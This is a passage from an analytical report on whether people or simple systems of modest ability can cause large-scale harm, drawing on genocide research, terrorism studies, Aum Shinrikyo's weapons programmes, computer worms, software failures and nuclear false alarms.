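Such totals can't show whether the killers were less able than other people. For that, researchers need the same information about people who did not kill. *An Economic Profile of Peasant Perpetrators of Genocide* had it almost by accident, because economists had surveyed about 350 rural households between 1989 and 1992, before anyone knew who would become a killer. In 2000, researchers traced the households again and recorded what each member had done. The survey's figures for Hutu males over the age of 12 whose schooling is known are these:

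| Schooling before the genocide | Men and boys | Perpetrators | Share who were perpetrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attended | 156 | 21 | 13% |
| Some primary school | 208 | 22 | 11% |
| Completed primary school | 57 | 10 | 18% |
| Beyond primary school | 14 | 5 | 36% |

Of the 58 perpetrators in the table, 26% had completed primary school, compared with 15% of the 377 others. If anything, the perpetrators were slightly better schooled than the people they lived among.

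I would not put much weight on the size of that gap, since the top group contains only 14 people.

The comparison group also includes boys as young as 13, some of them too young to have finished primary school, while the youngest perpetrator was 16. When the study considered many characteristics together, age, sex, household income and earnings from off-farm work were among those that significantly predicted who would kill, but schooling was not. Better-schooled men may have been more likely to have off-farm work. The safest conclusion is that the killers in this sample were not noticeably less educated than other Hutu men.

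Schooling could reduce participation in mass killing by improving people's prospects and so giving them more to lose, or increase it if educated people are easier to mobilise or angrier when good jobs fail to appear. Friedman (2013), in *Local Economic Conditions and Participation in the Rwandan Genocide*, tested both theories by comparing court accusations with census data across 145 communes, administrative districts that each had about 45,000 Hutu residents on average. Where average schooling among Hutu was one standard deviation higher, the share accused of participating was 2.5 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 14%. Participation was lower where formal employment was higher, and it was the schooling of people without formal jobs that predicted violence.

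Friedman's main result is about places, so it can't establish that educated individuals were more likely to kill. In a commune with a good secondary school, a few graduates might have organised the violence while neighbours who had never been to school carried out most of it. Accusations are also an imperfect count of participants, because some people made false accusations to settle old scores and some killings left no witnesses. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that ignorance drove the genocide.

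The political scientist Omar McDoom surveyed 296 people from two Rwandan prefectures, one in the north and one in the south (*Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, 2005). They included prisoners, both those who had confessed and those who had not, and residents whom nobody had accused. In a later analysis of 294 people, McDoom found few statistically significant differences between perpetrators and the rest (*Why Some Killed and Others Did Not*, 2020). A sample of that size could miss small differences, but probably not a large gap in schooling.

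McDoom also estimates that one in five Hutu men committed an act of violence. He told Science News that anyone who describes the killers as ordinary men also has to explain why the other four in five did not take part. Ability seems unlikely to be the explanation, given how similar the two groups were. Men were more likely to take part if they lived near other participants or in the same household as one, which suggests that social ties mattered more.

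### Studies of terrorists' education

Studies of terrorists also find little evidence that poor education produces killers. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared the education of 129 Hezbollah fighters who had died in action with that of the Lebanese population of similar age. They found that 47% of the fighters had secondary schooling or more, compared with 38% of the population. They concluded that any connection between terrorism and poverty or education is indirect and probably weak, and suggested that terrorism resembles a violent form of political engagement, which tends to attract educated people.

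In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about 45% of the violent Islamists from the Muslim world whose university subject they could trace had studied engineering, several times its share among students in general. To explain this, they point to frustrated careers in stagnant economies and to a liking for order and certainty that may draw some people both to engineering and to extremism. They found that armed groups' recruitment of engineers for their technical skill explained little of the pattern.

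Neither study shows that terrorism requires education. Armed groups can often choose among volunteers, and may prefer educated ones even for jobs that others could do. Journalists and researchers can also trace a university graduate more easily than a man who left school at 12. And most terrorist attacks kill far too few people to count as large-scale harm, so findings about their perpetrators may not apply to people who kill hundreds or thousands.

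Education does seem to have affected how much damage terrorists did. In *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (2007), Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi found that Palestinian organisations gave older and better-educated bombers more important targets, and that these bombers failed less often and killed more people. The choice of targets presumably explains part of the difference, but the result fits the earlier threshold argument that a less able actor can succeed but a more able one is more dangerous.

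### Do able organisers direct ordinary killers?

The contrast between SS commanders with doctorates and Hamburg dockers suggests a division of labour in which able people plan a mass killing, ordinary people carry it out, and an institution supplies whatever the ordinary people lack. If so, modest intelligence would be enough for most of those involved, but not for the undertaking as a whole.

Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the Rwandan radio station that broadcast calls to kill, was a historian with a doctorate from Paris. The organisers of the genocide also deliberately used scarce resources. Verwimp analysed the records of 59,050 victims in one prefecture and found that the chance of dying by firearm depended on whether the victim died in a large massacre. He takes this as evidence of central organisation, because ordinary Rwandans did not own guns and killers acting on their own would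 not have produced such a pattern. He adds that organisers offered money, jobs and land to those who took part. Only one of the 210 prisoners in Straus's study said he had attacked alone.

McDoom's account of a small community in Shyanda, in the south, shows more clearly what an institution contributed. For more than two weeks after the president's assassination set off the genocide elsewhere, Hutu and Tutsi residents patrolled there together. Then officials from the commune arrived and made clear that they wanted the Tutsi found. A local butcher, long known as an extremist, organised groups of men, and most of the community's 41 Tutsi victims died within about a day. The butcher's intelligence and his long-held hatred of Tutsi had not changed, but he now had the backing of officials whose authority his neighbours still accepted, and the assurance that nobody would punish the killers.

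This supports the part of the reading about institutions, but not the part about able organisers. The butcher was an organiser, and there is no sign that he was unusually able or educated. Some educated people were also close to the killing. Several Einsatzgruppen commanders with doctorates led their units in the field, and five of the 14 best-schooled Hutu in the household survey were perpetrators.

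McDoom also argues that Rwandans did not kill simply because officials told them to. In his account, official backing started the violence in the south, but fear of the rebels, coercion, greed and conformity then sustained it. In LSE's *Social networks and close quarters*, he adds that in some areas killing began before extremists took control of the national government. Local initiative therefore mattered, though in the north it often came from local officials and soldiers, who were themselves part of an institution.

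Another difficulty is that some perpetrators killed more people than others. The prisoners in Straus's sample admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. Straus supposes, for illustration, that 180,000 of 200,000 perpetrators were like them and that there were 500,000 victims. The 180,000 would account for 126,000 deaths, and the remaining 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots for 374,000, or nearly 19 each. The calculation depends on prisoners telling the truth about how many people they killed, the subject they had most reason to lie about. The imbalance is smaller in the court records, where 11% of violent offenders were responsible for 25% of violent crimes, but these records count crimes rather than deaths.

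If Straus is even roughly right, researchers know least about the people who did most of the killing. These people had better weapons, more training or more zeal than the farmers around them. The samples largely leave them out, so researchers don't know whether they were also more intelligent.

### A ruler with little schooling

Some rulers who presided over mass killing were not well educated, which weakens the case that such killing requires able organisers. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda from 1971 to 1979, had only a few years of primary school. He joined the British colonial army, rose through the ranks and seized power in a coup. Estimates of the number killed under his rule vary widely, and many are around 300,000.

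Amin's career shows that a ruler can manage without schooling, but it doesn't show that a ruler can manage without intelligence. He won promotion under foreign officers, overthrew a president and held off rivals for eight years, so he may have been very good at judging people and exploiting their weaknesses. But he inherited an army and a civil service, and thousands of people carried out his orders. There is no test score for him that would help show how much of his power came from ability and how much from the army.

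Schooling is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends so much on money, on whether there is a school nearby and on whom the authorities admit. In the Rwandan household survey, 36% of the Hutu males whose schooling is known had never attended school, and they can't all have had low intelligence. Friedman quotes a historian who says that Belgian colonial rulers had favoured Tutsi in education for forty years. Schooling also raises scores on intelligence tests, so those scores partly reflect opportunity too.

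The household survey compared people from the same villages and generation, which removes some of these distortions. Its finding of little difference is therefore more informative than the contrast between SS lawyers and Hamburg policemen, who came from different social classes. But it still concerns people who joined a campaign that had already started with official support. Neither the policemen nor the farmers are a close comparison for lone attackers and small sects, who have no state to gather their victims or protect them from the police.

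## Case histories of individuals and small groups that attempted mass harm

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that tried to kill huge numbers of people in the 1990s, is the best-documented small group to have attempted mass harm without state backing. It had money and trained scientists, and the police mostly left it alone for several years, yet its chemical attacks killed only 22 people and its biological attacks apparently killed nobody.

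### Aum Shinrikyo

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, his sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. The Los Angeles Times (2001) put its reported assets at more than $1 billion.

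Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then its leaders had murdered a member who wanted to leave and a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son.

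In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the group's weapons programmes by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders, some of them on death row. Danzig had been US Navy secretary, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the study. Apparently nobody had questioned members closely about biological weapons before, because Japanese investigators focused more on the chemical attacks, which had killed people.

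Between 1990 and 1993, Aum repeatedly tried to spread the toxin that causes botulism and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Its targets included Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. No one is known to have fallen ill. The sect went ahead even though mice exposed to its supposed toxin stayed healthy, as did a member who fell into a vat of it and nearly drowned. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never had a dangerous form of either agent, but adds that it would probably have failed at several later steps anyway.

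Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, hoping to kill judges who were hearing a case against the sect. In March 1995 five members released it on Tokyo subway trains during the rush hour. The first attack killed eight people and the second 14, counting one victim of each who died years later. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes 5,800 people in Tokyo as seriously injured. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* makes the much weaker claim that an estimated six thousand sought medical attention.

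The sect had hoped to kill far more people than this and had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, though the plant never worked properly. But the Tokyo toll is an imperfect measure of how far the sect fell short. Hendrycks and colleagues say the motive was to bring about the end of the world, but the leaders also expected a police raid within days and hoped to disrupt it. They prepared the attack in a hurry because they had destroyed their stock of sarin after a newspaper reported traces of it near one of their sites. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the CNAS study's main findings, including that the chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested.

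### Why trained scientists failed

Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses at doctoral level, but both of Aum's biological agents came from bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying when he launched the study, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He thought a trained chemist could get further with written instructions. Endo was well educated, but he may have had modest skill at best in growing bacteria.

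In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the weapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues from cases like this that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee a weapon. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so a team has to learn by trial and error. Much of what it learns stays unwritten, and no single member knows all of it. How well the team uses this knowledge depends on management and on whether people can talk freely. In a later book with the same main title, she estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on biological weapons over sixty years and got less than that sum would suggest. By comparison, Aum spent about $10 million over six years.

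Even the original makers of a product can lose the know-how to make it. A book reviewer in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a foam material used in American Trident warheads. The specialists who had made it retired after the Cold War. When the government wanted more in the early 2000s, it ran into difficulties and rising costs, even though it had far more money than any sect and no need to hide from the police.

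Secrecy made Aum's shortage of know-how worse. The leaders did the key work themselves, which kept it hidden but cut them off from skills other members might have had. Asahara gave money and authority to people who were badly placed to judge the programmes and who, CNAS reports, exaggerated their progress to please him. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group is a poor setting for scientific judgement. Some members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. Repeated attempts can make up for a lack of skill if people notice and correct their mistakes, but nobody at Aum seems to have changed their mind because of the healthy mice or the man in the vat.

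The police also hindered Aum more than they realised. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. This delayed its biological weapons work by more than a year, and it did not resume that work in earnest until 1992.

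Explanations of Aum's failure differ in what they imply about other groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, replying to her reviewers in the roundtable, says that Aum's resources and stable surroundings made it operate more like a state than most terrorist groups do. If so, poorer groups on the run should find the task even harder. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, which suggests that a more sensible group might succeed. Iraq worked on biological weapons for twenty years and South Africa for twelve, and on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account neither produced one that could cause mass casualties. These state failures make it hard to blame Aum's failure on eccentricity alone, although she thinks the two governments also chose people for loyalty over competence.

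Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, agrees with her that a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in a basement is a fantasy. But he objects that she never makes clear what would count as success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans argues that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident with an unfinished product, and that a weapon has to include a working means of delivery. She may be right about the word "weapon", but a substance that no army would accept could still kill a great many people. Sverdlovsk gives more reason to worry about states than about people of modest skill, since the facility had decades of Soviet research behind it.

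Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument may also become dated. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asks whether it will hold for newer tools such as gene editing, and the same question applies to AI systems that might supply some of the missing know-how. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not treat the barrier as permanent. She opposes letting hostile groups waste their money on biological weapons, because something unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another.

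### Attacks that needed little skill

On 18 February 2003 Kim Dae-han, a 56-year-old former taxi driver partly paralysed by a stroke, set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea. The fire killed 192 people, almost nine times as many as Aum's two sarin attacks together. Kim, who survived, had no organisation behind him and no special training. He apparently wanted to die with other people rather than to kill any particular number.

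The railway contributed far more to the disaster than he did. The carriages had flammable interiors, and a second train pulled in alongside the burning one. Its doors shut with passengers still inside, and many of them died. South Korean operators afterwards replaced the interiors of their trains. When a man in his sixties set fire to a moving train in Seoul in May 2025, hundreds of passengers got out and nobody died. The two men did much the same thing, so their ability can't account for the difference in deaths.

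On 14 July 2016, a delivery driver named Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel drove a hired lorry into a holiday crowd in Nice and killed 86 people before police shot him. He needed a crowded street and the ability to drive a lorry, which millions of people have. The death toll falls just short of the hundreds that this report counts as large-scale harm.

Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, deliberately crashed it in the French Alps in March 2015, killing all 150 people on board. He was a qualified pilot but not, as far as anyone has reported, an exceptional one. He had hidden from his employer that doctors had declared him unfit to work. His access to the controls set him apart from other suicidal people. When the captain left the cockpit, Lubitz locked him out. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks to keep hijackers out, but this also made it harder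 to stop a pilot who intended to crash.

These attacks show that modest intelligence suffices for the lowest order of magnitude of large-scale harm. On more than one occasion, a lone attacker of ordinary ability has killed between 100 and 200 people. The attacks provide little evidence about how often such attempts succeed. The Daegu fire became famous because it was far deadlier than other arson attacks, most of which kill nobody.

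### The Oregon poisonings and the anthrax letters

Unlike Aum, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh succeeded in spreading a biological agent. In 1984 they contaminated food in restaurants in a town near their commune in rural Oregon, to keep local people from voting in a county election. They made 751 people ill with salmonella, and nobody died. The plotters included a nurse who ran the commune's medical services. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left the case out of her book because it was a crude, local contamination and not a mass-casualty weapon. That is a reasonable way to define her subject, but the poisonings show that people of modest skill can spread a biological agent when they need only to make people sick.

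The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had much greater skill, if the FBI identified the right man. The letters went to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. On the FBI's account, one man did what Aum's team could not because he had the right experience and worked in a state laboratory that already held the material. The letters to news organisations advised readers to take penicillin, but those to the senators told them they would die, so it is unclear how many people the sender meant to kill.

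### September 11 and the step to thousands

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the 19 hijackers. Fifteen of the hijackers only had to overpower crews and control passengers. The other four flew the planes. They had trained mostly at ordinary American flying schools, where instructors considered at least one of them a poor pilot. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who proposed the plot, had an engineering degree, and Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, had studied town planning in Hamburg. They were capable people, but little in the plot seems to have required exceptional talent. The official American inquiry estimated that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, far less than Aum spent on biological weapons alone.

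| Case | Skill | Access | People involved | Deaths | Intended scale | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological, 1990–93 | Scientists trained in other specialities | Money and private premises | About a dozen leaders, with helpers | None known | Mass death | Missing know-how, secrecy, bad judgement |
| Aum, chemical, 1994–95 | Trained chemists | Money and its own plant | About a dozen leaders, with helpers | 22 | Mass death, though Tokyo was partly a diversion | Production failures, haste under police pressure |
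| Daegu, 2003 | Ordinary | A public train | 1 | 192 | Unclear, probably far fewer | Escape and rescue |
| Nice, 2016 | Ordinary driver | A hired lorry and an open street | 1 attacker | 86 | Probably as many as possible | Police |
| Germanwings, 2015 | Ordinary for a pilot | The cockpit | 1 | 150, including himself | Everyone on board | The size of the aircraft |
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Some medical training | Public restaurants | A small group of commune leaders and helpers | 0 (751 ill) | Enough illness to swing a local election | The limited aim, a treatable illness |
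| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Expert, if the FBI is right | A state laboratory | 1, if the FBI is right | 5 | Unclear | Few letters, medical treatment |
| September 11, 2001 | Competent planners, newly trained pilots | Airliners, money, a refuge in Afghanistan | 19 hijackers and a larger organisation | 2,977, without the hijackers | Thousands | Evacuation, passengers who fought back |

The September 11 attacks are the hardest case for the view that people of modest skill can't kill thousands without a state or an existing hazard. The Taliban government helped indirectly by sheltering al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, where the group chose the hijackers from a much larger number of recruits in its camps. A group without a refuge might have been able to do the same, since much of the preparation took place in Germany and the United States. But this is uncertain, because the refuge also gave the planners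 time to find suitable men and replace those who dropped out.

The September 11 hijackers relied on an existing hazard and brought very little destructive power of their own. Engineers had already built the airliners and the towers, and thousands of people were at work inside the buildings. The plot also relied on crews and passengers expecting a hijacker to land and make demands. That expectation lasted less than two hours. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field far from its target. The same plan would probably have failed the next day because people knew that hijackers might crash the plane.

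Other small groups have killed hundreds. Arsonists killed around 400 people in a cinema in Abadan, Iran, in 1978, and a bomb on an Air India flight killed 329 in 1985. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, but Hamas governed Gaza and the attackers numbered in the thousands. No individual or small group of modest skill appears to have killed thousands without a state's help or a hazard that other people had created.

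Aum tried to create its own means of mass killing and mostly failed, while the deadlier attackers took over means that others had created. This distinction is one of degree, since every attacker uses something that already exists, but it separates most of the cases fairly well. A man with a kitchen knife uses somebody else's invention but still has to do nearly all the harm himself, whereas Lubitz needed only to misdirect an airliner to kill everyone on board.

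Some hazards are far larger than an airliner. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, asks why an armed group would spend years on a germ weapon that might never work if it already held a large dam, as Islamic State briefly held Iraq's Mosul Dam in 2014. He supposes that destroying the dam could drown half a million people. Islamic State didn't destroy it, and had needed an army to capture it. Hazards of that size are usually guarded, which is one reason lone attackers target trains and crowded streets instead.

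### Plots that nobody hears about

Known cases are an unrepresentative sample. Most of what Aum did with biological weapons went unnoticed at the time. In 1993 neighbours of one of its buildings complained of a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. If the sect had broken up that year, the public might never have learned of its biological programme. In Oregon, investigators took about a year to establish that the restaurant poisonings were deliberate. Other groups have presumably tried and failed without leaving any public trace.

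Missing failures affect the estimate of risk in two ways. They mean that more people have attempted mass harm than the record suggests, and also that a smaller share of them succeeded. A simple calculation shows how much the second point could matter. Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known non-state attempts to make and spread biological weapons of their kind, and neither caused mass casualties. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance of two failures would be

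(1 − p)²

If each group independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability that two groups both fail is (1 − *p*)². This stays above 5% until *p* reaches 0.78, so two failures can't rule out even a high chance of success. If thirty more groups had failed unseen, the same reasoning would put the upper limit on *p* at about 9%. Real attempts differ too much for either figure to serve as an estimate, but a handful of known cases can't show that the task is nearly impossible.

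Foiled plots introduce another bias. The police may catch inept plotters most easily, so a study of prisoners could make attackers in general look less able than they are. This objection applies less to Aum, because its biological attacks failed without the police stopping them. The Los Angeles Times reported that complaints from neighbours, parents and former members had not led to a prosecution, and that the evidence had been there all along. Aum is therefore better evidence of technical difficulty than a plot that ended in an early arrest.

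Danzig and colleagues warn that Aum's failures came before or alongside its successes, so a failed attempt may be a sign of worse to come. Danzig compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many empty chambers are no protection against a loaded one. The warning is useful to police, but Aum's persistence succeeded only with chemical weapons. Its biological attacks were as harmless in 1993 as in 1990.

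Predictions of catastrophic terrorist attacks have a poor record so far. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Aum Shinrikyo attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Hymans noted in 2016 that the biological catastrophe often predicted since 2001 had not happened. But relying on past attacks would have misled people too. As of August 2001, the deadliest known terrorist attack by a small group had killed fewer than 500 people. On September 11, 19 men killed about six times as many.

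## Large-scale damage by pathogens, simple programs and faulty software

Influenza has killed far more people than any terrorist group, though a virus can't plan, learn or want anything. Computer programs that can't do these things either have grounded flights and erased data on companies' computers. Such pathogens and programs can do great damage if they copy themselves, act faster than people can respond, or reach many identical or connected targets. They seem to be the best evidence that something very simple can cause large-scale harm, although it is debatable how simple some of them are.

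### Influenza and Covid-19

Nickol and Kindrachuk (2019), in *A year of terror and a century of reflection*, put the toll of the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million deaths among an estimated 500 million infections. According to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, researchers in the 1920s estimated about 21.5 million deaths, and no estimate reached 50 million until 2002. Records from the time are poor. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts instead of death registers and estimated about 2 million deaths for Japan, at least four times the previous figures.

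For Covid-19, researchers estimate excess deaths, which are deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic. For 2020 and 2021, *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) gives about 14.8 million, and *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) gives about 18.2 million.

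Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If *R* stays the same, the number of new cases that one case leads to in the *n*th round of infection is

R^n

A virus has no intelligence, and the size of its outbreak depends heavily on *R*. With an *R* of 2, the twentieth round has about a million new cases. If each round takes three days, this happens two months after the first case. With an *R* of 1.5, the twentieth round has only about 3,300 new cases, and with an *R* of 0.9, the outbreak dies out after ten cases in all, on average.

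*R* falls as more people become immune, so a disease that starts with an *R* of 2 stops growing once half the population is immune. *The 1918 influenza pandemic in New York City* (Yang, Petkova and Shaman, 2013) found that successive waves there seem to have started growing at similar rates and then weakened. Crowding raises *R*, and armies were then packing young men into camps and troopships, which must have helped the disease spread. *The influenza of 1918* (Humphreys, 2018) uses the American military as a case study of what favoured both the virus and the bacterial pneumonia that killed so many of its victims.

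### Computer worms

Pandemics take months, so people have at least some time to close schools and develop vaccines, but a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) may spread before anyone can respond.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first worms on the internet in November 1988. He apparently didn't mean to damage anything, but he misjudged how often the program should copy itself to machines that already had it, so these machines filled up with copies until they were too slow to use. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

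The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 computers on 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long, about as much data as sixty words of English. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had needed about 37 minutes to double. Slammer contained no instructions to destroy anything, but its copies clogged networks with traffic. Cash machines failed, airlines cancelled flights, and an emergency call centre in Washington state lost its data-entry terminals.

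Starting from one machine, it takes 16.2 doublings to reach 75,000:

16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds

At that rate Slammer would have filled all its hosts in about 2.3 minutes. In fact it took about ten minutes to infect 90% of them. Part of the reason is that the worm tried addresses at random, so as it spread, more of its attempts reached machines that already had it. The standard equation for this kind of growth is

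new infections per second = r × I × (1 − I/N)

where *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the number of vulnerable ones and *r* is the initial growth rate. With Slammer's figures, the equation gives about 2.7 minutes to reach 90%, so wasted attempts explain only about half a minute of the delay. Congestion probably explains most of the rest. After about three minutes many networks had no capacity left, and new copies of the worm had to compete for it with old ones. Slammer slowed down largely because it was already doing so much damage.

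The worm also worked despite being badly written. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found two mistakes in how it generated random addresses, which meant that any one copy could try only some of the addresses on the internet. But the thousands of copies started from different random numbers, so together they could reach nearly every address.

Many network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Only a defence already in place could have stopped it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, but the owners of those 75,000 machines had not installed it.

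NotPetya, which made the data on infected computers unusable, caused far greater losses. It spread in June 2017 from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world. Fortune (2018) reported that the British and American governments attributed it to Russia, which denied responsibility. The attackers were apparently targeting Ukraine. Insurance Journal (2019) describes the American drug company Merck as collateral damage. A server in its Ukrainian office was running infected tax software, and NotPetya spread from there through the company.

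The White House put the total damage at $10 billion, which is hard to check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* put the losses companies had reported by late 2017 at $1.2 billion. Later figures for six of the biggest victims, including $870 million for Merck, add up to about $2.3 billion. Many other companies never published their losses, so the real total must be higher, but it could be well below the official estimate.

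### Errors without malice

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software for 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million, although no attacker or self-copying program was involved. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American financial regulator, a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. That server still contained an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 and had accidentally broken in 2005 by moving the part that counted how many shares it had traded. Orders meant for the new code switched the old function on. Because it could no longer detect when an order was complete, it kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

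Knight's staff could have stopped this earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they didn't usually read such messages. After trading started, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because those servers then began using the old function too. Knight had no automatic control to halt trading when its total exposure passed a limit.

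The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 reached many more organisations. That morning CrowdStrike, a security software company, sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between one part of the software, which was written to receive 21 inputs, and another, which supplied only 20. Neither the company's tests nor its earlier updates had depended on the twenty-first input, so nobody noticed the mismatch for months. The new update did depend on it, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing value.

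CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). But it had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Repairs were slow because someone had to go to each computer and fix it by hand.

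The estimate in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurer Parametrix, covers only the largest American companies and excludes Microsoft. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. The failed services included 239 that dealt directly with patients, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring. The researchers measured outages over the internet, so their results don't show whether any patients were harmed.

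Whether financial losses like these count as large-scale harm depends on how one compares money with deaths. When American government agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value preventing one death at very roughly $10 million. At that rate, Knight's loss is equivalent to about 46 deaths, well short of large-scale harm. The CrowdStrike losses are equivalent to about 540 deaths, and NotPetya's to 1,000 if the White House's estimate was right. The comparison is crude, because insurance can spread financial losses across many people but not deaths. But it suggests that the harm from the costliest software failures so far is comparable to the loss of an airliner or, at most, a few, and far smaller than that of the great pandemics.

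### Nuclear false alarms

Faulty warnings of nuclear attack could have led to much greater harm. On 9 November 1979, computers at several American military command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But radar sites detected no missiles, satellite data didn't confirm the attack either, and after about six minutes leaders decided not to retaliate.

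Accounts of the incident don't entirely agree. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. It also says the alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, but Kimball (2019) places that 3 a.m. call in June 1980, during another false alarm in which computers reported 2,200 missiles.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report this to his superiors as an attack. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he thought it was a false alarm mainly because the Americans would have launched far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was fairly new, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. He couldn't be sure he was right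 until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed.

Petrov needed courage and good sense, but his reasoning was not especially difficult. It mattered more that the computers could report an attack but had no means of launching one. In AI terms, they lacked the permissions. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, relied on this when he wrote to President Carter about false alarms in 1980. Time reported that he admitted automated warnings might sometimes mislead, but said there was no chance of anyone taking irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer information.

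I find that too confident. Relations between the two countries were fairly calm in November 1979, and people were sceptical of the warning from the start. During a crisis they might have been readier to believe it. But if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have shared his doubts, so it is hard to say how close the world came to nuclear war. People's options also depended on how much time they had. Six minutes was long enough to check with the radar sites, but Slammer had probably done most of its damage by then.

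### Skill that somebody spent earlier

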